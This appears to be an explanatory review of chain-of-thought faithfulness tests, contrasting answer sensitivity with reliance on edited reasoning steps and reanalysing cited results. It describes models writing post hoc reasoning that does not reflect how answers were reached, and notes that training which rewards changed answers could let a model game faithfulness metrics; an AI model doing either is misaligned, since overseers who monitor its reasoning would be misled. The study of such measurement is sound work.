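# Sensitivity and Reliance in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Tests

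## Chain-of-thought reasoning and the tests that edit it

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Given an arithmetic word problem, the model may restate the quantities, multiply two of them and then state the result. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) showed that prompting a model to reason this way raises accuracy. With eight worked examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Developers have since built models that write a long chain of thought before every reply, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) attributes many recent performance gains to these models.

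The chains also attracted interest as a record of how a model works. If the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, a person or a second model can inspect them and reject an answer that rests on a bad reason. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers it surveyed explicitly treat chain of thought as a technique for interpreting models. Proposals to monitor models by reading their reasoning also rest on the hope that the written steps produce the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) state in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that reading the chain is informative for a monitor only if the chain shapes the output.

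Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about explanations of language software in general. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending might trust the explanation attached to it and be wrong about what drove the prediction. They also reject human judgement of the text as a measure of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. They propose treating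 faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

The text of a chain of thought is not enough to establish how a model reached its answer, as a case from arithmetic shows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on the internal computations of the company's model, Claude. To add 36 and 59, Claude runs two paths in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Asked how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. On a different problem, the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no trace of the calculation Claude described, and when they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead there. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the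 computation, so a missing trace is weak evidence that the calculation did not happen. But the written derivations look equally competent in each case. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds evidence from inside instruction-tuned models that the answer is often fixed before the chain begins.

### Four edits to one chain

Tracing internal computations is slow, so most researchers instead use perturbation tests, in which they edit the chain and record what happens to the answer. These tests follow the earlier erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, in which a researcher deletes the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and expects the decision to change, or deletes the unimportant parts and expects it to stay the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied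 this idea to chains of thought with four tests that are still used.

One of their examples illustrates all four. In it, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. It restated the two figures, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, got 7.2% and picked that option from a list of five.

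| Test | What stands in place of the original chain | Does the model write the rest of the reasoning? | Outcome that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Its opening sentences only | No | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Its opening sentences, the last of them now wrong | Yes | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Its opening sentences, reworded | Yes | The answer stays the same |
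| Filler tokens | A row of dots | No | The answer changes |

Early answering cuts the chain off after each sentence in turn and has the model answer immediately. If the model already picks 7.2% when it has only the sentence about the 30% who own a television, the multiplication made no difference to its choice. The chain then looks post hoc, meaning that the model settled on its answer before writing the chain. If the answer keeps changing until the chain includes the multiplication, the chain looks more faithful.

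To add a mistake, the researchers have a separate model rewrite one sentence so that it contains an error. They discard everything after that sentence, and the tested model continues from there. In the television example, 24% became 20%. The model reasoned correctly from the wrong figure and arrived at 6%. This is the implied answer, meaning the one that follows from accepting the edited step and doing the remaining work correctly. But 6% was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the nearest option, although the original answer, 7.2%, is slightly nearer to 6%. The trial still counts towards faithfulness because the score depends only on whether the answer changed.

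Paraphrasing tests whether the model might be encoding useful information in its choice of words, where no human reader would find it. A language model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, so that it cannot add a solution. The tested model then completes the reasoning and answers. If the wording holds no hidden information, "Three in ten Huhulians have a television" should work as well as the original sentence, so a stable answer is a good sign in this test. The researchers did not reword the end of the chain because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and the model would have copied it.

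The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots. It addresses the suspicion that a chain helps only because longer text gives the model more room to compute, and that the model works out its answer outside the written steps. Lanham and colleagues scored this test and the paraphrasing test by accuracy. If dots had raised accuracy as a chain does, the written steps could not have been the reason for the gain. Later researchers usually record whether the model keeps its original answer after the edit, and the table uses this form of scoring. A changed answer then earns the better score in every test except paraphrasing, where the answer should stay the same.

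Many researchers now also score changes in probability. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, write z for the probability that the model gives its original answer with the chain intact, and z′ for the probability after the edit. They report three quantities:

- Δp = z − z′, the plain drop;
- Δlog p = log z − log z′, the relative drop, which a low starting value of z does not cap;
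- Φ, which is 1 if a different option now has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

The two differences detect changes in support that don't change the chosen option. All three measures count a loss of support for the original answer as faithfulness, regardless of which answer gains support.

In the same study, the paraphrases altered the chains so much that they changed the answer twice as often as inserted mistakes did. Resck and colleagues therefore classed paraphrasing as a form of corruption and counted a changed answer as faithful, as in the other tests. That may be the right reading of their data, but it means an unstable model would no longer score badly on any of the four tests.

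### What the first measurements found

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For early answering and adding mistakes, they plotted how often the model's answer matched its original answer against the share of the chain left intact, and used the area above the curve as the score. A model whose answer never changed would score 0. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the scores were 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for adding mistakes. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the scores were 0.02 and 0.07, and the model got 96% right with or without a chain.

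The scores only loosely follow how useful the chain is. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, writing a chain improved accuracy by only about one point. Yet LogiQA had the second-highest scores on both tests, meaning that the model's answers were relatively sensitive to changes in the chain.

Paraphrased chains gave almost the same accuracy as the originals, and rows of dots did not improve accuracy. On two of the question sets, accuracy fell slightly as the row of dots grew longer. Lanham and colleagues suggest that such sequences may lie outside the model's training distribution. If so, odd text can affect an answer for reasons unrelated to its content.

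They also compared models of different sizes with the simplest version of early answering, which checks whether a model's answer with no chain differs from its answer with a full one. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers again changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A natural explanation is that a model needs its chain less when it can answer without one.

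Later work supports that explanation. Jia and Mu corrupted numerical steps and let Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, continue from the error. The model then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. Resck and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. A one-word mistake changed the probability of 4% of answers to knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language in which models have far less knowledge to draw on.

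### Question decomposition

Researchers soon used the tests to compare prompting methods. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary chain of thought with two methods that break a question into smaller ones. For example, to answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes subquestions about when each band formed. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that omits the original question, and a final prompt combines the answers.

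One test truncated the model's reasoning and allowed no more. The other corrupted it by inserting a mistaken step and having the model rewrite everything after that step. The researchers used 300 questions from each of four sets and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They also ran a check that left the reasoning unedited and added a bias to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the bias, the reasoning has omitted something that affected the answers.

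| Average over four question sets | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation (area above the curve) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a corrupted step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that decomposition gives more faithful reasoning, though the factored version loses some accuracy. The evidence for factored decomposition is fairly good, since it came out ahead on every faithfulness measure. The evidence for chain-of-thought decomposition is mixed. Its answers changed three times as often as those of ordinary chain of thought when a step was corrupted, but the two methods barely differed under truncation, and biased prompts hurt decomposition more. The researchers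 put the measures on a common scale and averaged them, which ranked chain-of-thought decomposition above ordinary chain of thought. They didn't claim that any one measure deserves the most weight, and a reader who trusted the biased prompts most would reverse that ranking.

Even a model that followed its reasoning perfectly might keep its answer on some corrupted samples, so the corruption figures should be compared with a maximum that may be below 100%. The researchers informally judged that somewhat more than two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly lead to a different answer. In the rest, the mistake may have been harmless.

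### The inference behind the tests

Both 2023 papers tested models that nobody had trained on these tests, and both infer from a changed answer that the model was not ignoring its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues write cautiously that when an inserted mistake changes the answer, "the model is likely not ignoring the CoT". They intended each test to rule out one way of being unfaithful, and they note that reasoning that is not post hoc may still be unfaithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues go a little further and take the change to suggest greater faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which truncates and corrupts reasoning models' chains of thought in several languages, makes a considerably larger claim than Lanham and colleagues from the same kind of observation, namely that a changed answer suggests the model "is faithfully using its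 own reasoning".

Inferring from an unchanged answer that the model ignored its reasoning can also be wrong, because the model may detect that the corrupted step contradicts the question and correct it. Jia and Mu distinguish such self-correction from silently bypassing the error, but they found that the boundary between the two depends heavily on the instructions given to the labelling model.

There is no independent record of the true process to check any of this against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because each proxy rests on different assumptions and may capture a different aspect of it. Still, for the models of 2023, it was reasonable to infer that a model used its written steps if editing them changed its answer. Nothing in the models' training had rewarded changing an answer for its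 own sake, so a change needed some other explanation, and use of the written steps was the obvious candidate.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ended by proposing that developers train models to reason more faithfully, and researchers have since used the tests in work on such training. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models on preferences between pairs of outputs and uses all four tests as metrics. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) makes the edits part of the training. An automatic edit swaps a plus for a minus in the model's reasoning, and the model incurs a penalty if it still gives its original answer. The reported gain in faithfulness is as much as 70 percentage points, on a metric that measures how strongly the answer responds to edits of that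 kind. Because this training rewards changed answers, a model might learn to change its answer after an edit without basing it on what the steps say.

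## Changing an answer and relying on a step

A changed answer shows sensitivity, which is a weaker property than reliance. To state the difference exactly, let q be a question, r the reasoning that a model wrote for it, and r′ the same reasoning after an edit. A(q, r) is the answer that the model gives with q and r in its context. I(q, r′) is the implied answer. Then:

- Sensitivity: A(q, r′) ≠ A(q, r). The answer under the edited reasoning differs from the answer under the original reasoning.
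- Reliance: A(q, r′) = I(q, r′). The answer under the edited reasoning is the one that this reasoning implies.

In the television problem that Lanham and colleagues used, the edit from 24% to 20% implied an answer of 6%. If 6% had been an option, a model that changed its answer from 7.2% to 6% would have shown both sensitivity and reliance. A model that changed its answer from 7.2% to 15.6% would have shown only sensitivity.

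Comparing the answers before and after an edit measures sensitivity. Measuring reliance also requires knowing what answer the edited reasoning implies, and some edits leave reasoning that implies none. A chain that stops before the multiplication doesn't lead to any answer, and neither does a row of dots, so early answering and filler tokens can measure only sensitivity. Paraphrasing doesn't change the implied answer, so a model should keep its answer whether it relies on its steps or ignores them. Edits are informative about reliance when they imply a different answer from the original.

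A model that gives the answer implied by an altered step may be relying on that step, but it may also be copying a stated conclusion. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning. In one version, they inserted a bare assertion that a different option was correct. In the other, a second model wrote an argument for the new conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult graduate-level questions, a 32-billion-parameter model gave the new conclusion as its answer in 17% of cases after the bare assertion and 43% after the argument. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 23% and 20%. The larger model's answers apparently depended on the reasons given, while the smaller model's matches look more like copying.

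### Four ways to change an answer

An answer can change because the model follows the edited content, reacts to odd style, becomes less confident because the context is broken, or detects an error and abandons its original answer. Only following the content is reliance. A model that follows the television edit multiplies 0.2 by 0.3 and answers 6%. If the edit had replaced 24% with 40%, the same model would have answered 12%.

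An edited sentence may differ from its neighbours in vocabulary, length or formatting, and these differences can affect a model's answer even when the steps' claims stay the same. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from mathematical word problems. The researchers put a wrong number into a correct chain and, in one condition, also replaced ten non-numerical characters in the text before it. These typing errors left the logic intact, but GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered the correct answer more often with them than without them. Yee and colleagues had expected this, since untidy text is a reason to suspect further mistakes. Because the typing errors made the models more likely to return to the original answer, they would have lowered the models' sensitivity scores. Odd text might raise the scores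 in another setting, but either way they would partly reflect how the text looks.

A damaged context can also make a model less certain in general. Suppose a question has five options and a model gives 90% probability to its original answer. After an edit, this falls to 30% and the other four options get 17.5% each. The model still chooses the same answer, and the edit has added no information about the question, but the drop, z − z′, is 0.6. A less even split of the other 70% could also change the chosen answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* scores corrupted chains by this drop, so it gives the same score whether the 0.6 is lost to general uncertainty or moves to the implied answer.

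Error detection is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a model compares the edited step with the question, finds 20% where the question has 24%, and then gives an answer other than 7.2%. Correcting the error would lead back to 7.2%, so something else must explain the change. The model may treat the mistake as a sign that the whole approach was wrong and try another option. Or training that penalises unchanged answers may have taught it to abandon its original answer whenever it detects a mistake.

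Such a model does read the step. It would keep its answer after a harmless rewording, which contains no error, and it could ignore odd punctuation, so a researcher who checked only for reactions to style would find nothing wrong. But the content of the step does not influence which answer replaces 7.2%. Changing the figure in the step to 20% or to 40% would produce the same new answer, although the first implies 6% and the second 12%.

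Published scoring rules differ on this case. Xiong and colleagues insert a misleading step and have a language model classify what the tested model writes next. If the tested model explicitly corrects the step, it must keep its original conclusion to count as faithful. If it follows the step, its conclusion must change in the way the step implies. A model that explicitly corrects the step and then picks a third option therefore does not count as faithful.

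Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, would give that model credit. Their benchmark places a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. They call the answer that a piece of text supports its stance, and they require two things:

- Causal influence: the stance of the reasoning or of the final answer differs from what it was without the flawed argument.
- Stance consistency: each part of the output supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with the earlier part. This must hold both with and without the flawed argument.

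A model that names the flaw, argues for a third option and chooses it would satisfy both conditions. This is arguably faithful, since the text records what the model rejected and why. But the model does not rely on the flawed argument, because its answer does not follow from that argument.

Causal influence alone is a form of sensitivity, and it can be almost universal even when coherence is rare. In a side experiment on mathematics, Han and colleagues found causal influence in 97% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and over 99% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outputs after the flawed argument were consistent in 10% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 87% for Claude. GPT-5.1 often treated the inserted argument as the user's and criticised it, so Han and colleagues left both models out of their main comparison. The figures are therefore poor evidence about which model is more faithful, but they do show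 that a sensitivity score alone reveals little.

### Counting implied answers

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 multiple-choice questions with five options. A researcher edits one step in each chain so that it implies a particular wrong option. Each model changes 80 answers, so a test that counts changes gives both the same score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer kept | 20 | 20 |
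| Changed to the implied answer | 76 | 4 |
| Changed to another option | 4 | 76 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Implied-answer rate | 76% | 4% |
| Implied-answer rate expected by chance | 20% | 20% |
| Difference from chance | +56 points | −16 points |

The chance figure assumes that a model leaves its original answer for some unrelated reason and picks at random among the other four options. A quarter of the 80 changed answers, or 20, would then be the implied answer by luck. In general, let s be the share of answers that change, m the implied-answer rate and k the number of options. The rate above chance is

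m − s/(k − 1).

A related calculation estimates what fraction of the changes came from following the edit. Call this fraction f, and assume that all other changes are random. The share of changed answers that match the implied answer is then m/s = f + (1 − f)c, where c = 1/(k − 1). Solving for f gives

f = (m/s − c)/(1 − c).

For Model A this is (0.95 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.93, so following the edit would explain roughly 75 of its 80 changes. For Model B the result is −0.27. A fraction cannot be negative, so the assumption of random choice must be wrong. Model B gave the implied answer 4 times, where random choice would have produced about 20. It may be detecting the error in the edited argument and avoiding the option it leads to, but a strong preference for some other fallback option could produce the same figure.

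This calculation doesn't work for questions with only two options. If the original answer was "yes" and the edited reasoning implies "no", any change is a change to "no". Chance agreement is therefore 100%, so the rate above chance is always zero and the formula for f divides by zero. On yes/no questions, Model A and Model B would both have given the implied answer 80 times.

This affects existing benchmarks such as *RFEval*, in which three of the seven tasks (3,121 of 7,186 items) ask for true or false. A fourth task, writing code, scores the final answer only as correct or incorrect. In the multiple-choice tasks, the flawed argument must support exactly one wrong option, so a test could check whether the model moves to that option, but the causal-influence condition accepts a move to any option. The consistency condition helps somewhat because it covers the text that the model writes after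 the flawed argument. On a true/false item, though, the direction of a changed answer adds no information beyond the fact that it changed.

Xiong and colleagues compared an edit that implied a specific new answer with one that didn't. The first relabelled the options, so that A became B and B became C, and a model that followed it had to shift its answer to match. The second put a mistake into the option the model had chosen, and a switch to any other option counted. When the inserted step read like a normal continuation, relabelling gave lower faithfulness scores for all six models on both question sets. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 40% on GPQA Diamond with relabelling and 54% with the other edit. A stricter target would produce such a gap, but the unfamiliar task of relabelling options might too. When the same edits were written as the model reconsidering its work, the gap nearly closed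 for the four larger models on GPQA Diamond and reversed for five of the six models on a set of easier factual questions, so the strictness of the target can't be the only cause.

Random choice is also only a rough baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that 60% of a model's changed answers go to one tempting option regardless of the edit. If the edits usually point to that option, about 48 of 80 changes would match the implied answer even if the model ignored the edited step. This could happen when the edits are meant to be plausible mistakes, since those tend to lead to tempting options. A better baseline is how often the model picks that option after a disturbance that doesn't point to it.

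Open-ended questions reduce the problem because a model is unlikely to give a particular number or phrase by accident. *CRoS* (2026) uses them for this reason in a related test, which adds to each question a hint at a wrong answer and checks whether the chain acknowledges the hint. The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so that a wrong answer is easier to attribute to the hint. In a test that edits steps, open-ended questions would bring c close to zero, and Model A's 76 matches would need almost no correction. A very common mistake could still produce some matches by coincidence.

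Some answers would change without any edit. Language models often choose words partly at random, so a second run on the same question can end differently. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran several faithfulness tests on eleven open models and found that the results varied considerably between runs. On a common-sense task with two options, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 got 48% right with a chain of thought, about what guessing would achieve. The mistake test nevertheless counted 43% of its chains as faithful. A model that guessed on every run would change half its answers between any two runs. Llama 2 might have been following bad reasoning closely, but the score does not rule out guessing.

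### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer also does not establish that the model ignored its reasoning. Yee and colleagues checked by hand that each wrong number they inserted would lead to a wrong final answer if the model carried it through, so a correct final answer meant that the model had recovered from the error. They count the recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it. They count it as unfaithful if the model reached the correct answer without mentioning the mistake, because the answer then did not follow from the written steps. A test that compares only the answers before and after the edit scores both kinds of recovery as a failure to use the reasoning.

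Recovery depended on how easily the model could notice and undo the error. All three models recovered more often when the error added 101 to a number than when it added 1. Yee and colleagues also varied the position of the error for GPT-4. It recovered most often from a miscopied number, whose correct value still appeared in the question or an earlier step. It recovered less often from a wrong result at the point of calculation, where the text contained no correct copy, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. An unchanged answer after a miscopied number may therefore come from careful reading of the rest of the text.

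Silent correction may be less common in reasoning that nobody has edited. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model made a mistake and then corrected it without comment, and found no evidence of them except where the model had probably seen the question during training. The models and methods differ from those of Yee and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. But a model that often makes silent corrections after an edit may not make them in its ordinary reasoning.

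An answer can also stay the same after an edit because another step contains the same information. The original television chain gives the figure 24% and then repeats it in "24% of 30%". If a researcher changes only the first mention, the model can take the figure from the second. Changing only the second may leave the answer unchanged for the same reason. Changing both might change the answer, which would show that the model had used the information. Tests that edit one step at a time would classify each mention as unused.

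The question often contains the other copy of the information in the edited step. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that when a model hardly needs its chain to answer correctly, the mistake test cannot distinguish faithfulness to the chain from faithfulness to the question. A model that answers 7.2% because the question gives 24% has good grounds for its answer, even though it does not meet the definition of relying on the edited step. A low implied-answer rate is therefore weaker evidence that a model does not use its reasoning than a high rate is that it does.

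### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank also raise a more general objection, which applies to reliance as well as sensitivity. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, but the existing tests only compare the model's outputs on specially constructed inputs. They therefore measure self-consistency, which Parcalabescu and Frank call necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model's explanations and answers could agree even if separate internal processes produced them. A good result is also provisional, since a different edit might reveal an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the existing tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, and the kind of test they want to a lie detector.

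They support the argument by showing that the tests disagree. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of its explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, hardly ever changed its answer, so it scored 0% on early answering and close to 100% on paraphrasing, where a stable answer counts as faithful. These results are good evidence that the tests don't measure one common property. They are weaker evidence that no test reveals anything about the model's internal process, because several research groups designed the tests to detect different failures. The claim that self-consistency is necessary also may not hold for the mistake test, since a model that openly corrects an error has a good reason to keep its answer.

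Han and colleagues accept that the text a model generates need not correspond to its internal computation. They argue that a practical measure based on behaviour is still necessary, because a complete account would have to interpret every internal value and researchers have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness. This justifies using behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that they measure more than consistency.

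Editing the reasoning is an experiment. The model computes its answer from an input that includes the chain, and the researcher changes the chain while holding the question and the model fixed. If the model always takes the most probable next word, as in the main experiments of Han and colleagues and of Xiong and colleagues, the same input should give the same answer each time. A difference between the answers before and after the edit is then an effect of the edit. Comparing an answer with an explanation written afterwards cannot show such an effect, because the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

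The effect shows that the answer depended on the text of the chain for this question and this edit, but it does not identify which of the four causes was at work. If many different edits each produce the answer they imply, the effect very probably depends on the content of the steps, which is a much stronger finding. Something absent from the chain, such as a suggestion in the user's prompt, could still have influenced the answer.

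The effect also does not show that the original chain produced the original answer. A model might settle on 7.2% from the question alone and then write a chain that agrees. This is a realistic possibility, given Cox and colleagues' evidence that answers are often fixed before the chain begins. If a researcher then edits the chain so that it leads to 6%, the model may follow the written steps and answer 6%. The model would pass the test for reliance, and the result would correctly show that the chain can override its first answer. But in the original run the chain agreed with that answer, and the model would have answered 7.2% even without the chain.

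## How models react to reasoning they would not have written

An edited chain contains text that the model would rarely have written itself. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so its own chains consist mostly of words it rated as likely. If a model restating the television problem gives 24% a probability of 0.999 and 20% a probability of 0.0001, a researcher who changes the figure to 20% has chosen a continuation that the model would produce about once in 10,000 runs. The new figure also conflicts with the question, which still gives 24%, and with any later steps that the researcher leaves in place. A truncated chain contains only the model's own words, but the model has to answer at a point where it would have kept writing.

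Text is off-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data or unlike what the model would write at that point. Text can meet one of these criteria without the other. Human writing contains many small slips, so a model has probably seen plenty of wrong sums in training, often followed by a correction, even if it almost never makes such slips itself. A row of dots in place of a solution is unusual in both respects. In either case, the model may change its answer because the text is strange. It may also keep its answer for that reason, if it has learned to disregard steps that look wrong.

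### Deleting parts of an input

Researchers met this problem earlier in feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's decision. In an erasure test on photographs, a researcher deletes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. But the deletion leaves flat patches unlike anything in the photographs the model was trained on. Accuracy may fall because the photograph has lost important information or because it no longer resembles the training data.

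In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called remove and retrain. They removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked as most important from both the training and test images, then trained a new classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images with pixels missing, a fall in accuracy reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar input. By this measure, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

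The drawback is that retraining produces a different classifier from the one whose decisions needed explaining. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and the original model used only "awful". When "awful" is deleted, a retrained model can learn to use "dreadful" instead. The retrained model stays accurate, even though the original depended on the deleted word.

Later researchers made deletions familiar to the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase et al., 2021) argued that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs partly reflect accidents such as a model's random starting weights, and proposed training models on inputs with parts removed. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on text with random words masked. A researcher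 can then mask any words and query the same model without retraining it.

In masked fine-tuning, the correct label stays the same when the input changes. Let x̃ be an input with some words masked and y its correct label. Training minimises

−log p(y | x̃),

and a model does best by giving each label the probability that the remaining words warrant. If the masked words made no difference, the model learns to keep its answer. Now suppose that training penalises a model for keeping its original answer, a, after an edit to its reasoning, for example by minimising

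−log(1 − p(a | q, r′)).

Exposing a model to edited inputs can repair a measurement, because it removes unfamiliarity as a cause of changed answers. But rewarding the model for changing its answer on those inputs can spoil the measurement. The model does best by giving its original answer zero probability whatever the edit was, so it only has to recognise that an edit was made.

Even exposing a model to corrupted chains of thought during training influences how it treats errors, because the developer has to choose a target answer for each example. The model learns to repair errors if the target is the correct answer, and to follow them if it is the answer the corrupted step implies. The models in the studies below were not trained on perturbation tests, so their reactions are a baseline for such training.

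### The sentence that states the answer

Many chains end by stating the answer, and a model that reads the whole chain can simply repeat it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much this matters on GSM8K problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". An automatic edit corrupted the first, middle or final third of each solution by swapping operations and adding one to numbers. The model was then given the edited solution and asked to answer the problem.

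Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, got 97% right with intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference, but corrupting the final third lowered accuracy to 21%. Garcia then replaced the answer line with a sentence that contained no number, without changing the reasoning. After this change, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76.

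The reported p-value, 0.022 for 300 problems, indicates that the remaining 4-point drop is probably real, but it does not test the 19-fold ratio. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the original-format figures come from 300 problems or 100, though a difference this large is unlikely to depend on the sample size.

The last steps had therefore seemed important mostly because they included the answer line. The model must still have used the rest of the reasoning, since it solved only 6% of the problems without a worked solution and 96% with a solution that lacked its answer line. Yet corrupting any one third of such a solution lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. The model could evidently recover from errors in one part by using the question and the other parts.

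Garcia also combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B (%) | Accuracy of Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

When the answer line was correct, the models gave the right answer for almost every corrupted solution. Garcia's conclusion that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line holds when the line is correct and accuracy is already close to 100%. But when the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and about 31 in the larger one. The reasoning had considerable influence, though usually less than the answer line.

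Other models differed widely in how often they followed a last line that stated the wrong answer after correct reasoning.

| Model | Gave the correct answer (%) | Gave the wrong stated answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 28 | 63 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 73 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39 | 30 |
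| Qwen3-14B | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94 | 1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some runs used a more emphatic last line than others. Qwen 2.5-7B also often put a minus sign in front of the number, and Garcia counted these answers as matches. If they are excluded, the model followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, though it still never gave the correct answer. On a single version of the test with 100 problems, the rate at which Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong line fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The effect may therefore be a weakness of small models. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

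The effect also depended on where the wrong answer appeared. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came last, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question. Who wrote the steps seems to have mattered less. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases when it had written the preceding steps itself, and in 63% when they came from the dataset. Unfamiliar reasoning therefore cannot explain the result, although the model had not written the inserted line.

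The models here reacted to content only by repeating a stated number, which is poor evidence of reliance. If a chain's steps lead to 24 but its last line gives 25, it has no single implied answer, so researchers must decide before scoring it whether the steps or the last line determines its answer.

Phi-3-mini clearly reacted to the form of one of Garcia's replacement sentences, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", which made it reverse the sign of its answer on 58 of 100 problems. Replacing that sentence with "The calculation above gives the result." raised accuracy from 41% to 90%, although neither sentence contains a number or changes what the steps imply. The "Therefore" sentence was so disruptive that corrupting the final third of the reasoning, including that sentence, raised accuracy from 41% to 53%. A researcher who counted changed answers would have recorded many here, but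 the content of the reasoning would have caused few of them.

Garcia proposes a three-part protocol for corruption studies:

- Compare accuracy with the chain and with the question alone. If the chain doesn't help, the model may be answering from the question, and results about individual steps mean little.
- Record where the chains state the final answer, and treat a fixed position as a possible confound.
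- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

For chains that end with an answer line, Garcia adds a second run with that line removed. The protocol would detect a model that repeats the last line or does not need its chain. But it does not test whether a changed answer is the one the chain implies, or whether harmless text in the same place would also have changed the answer.

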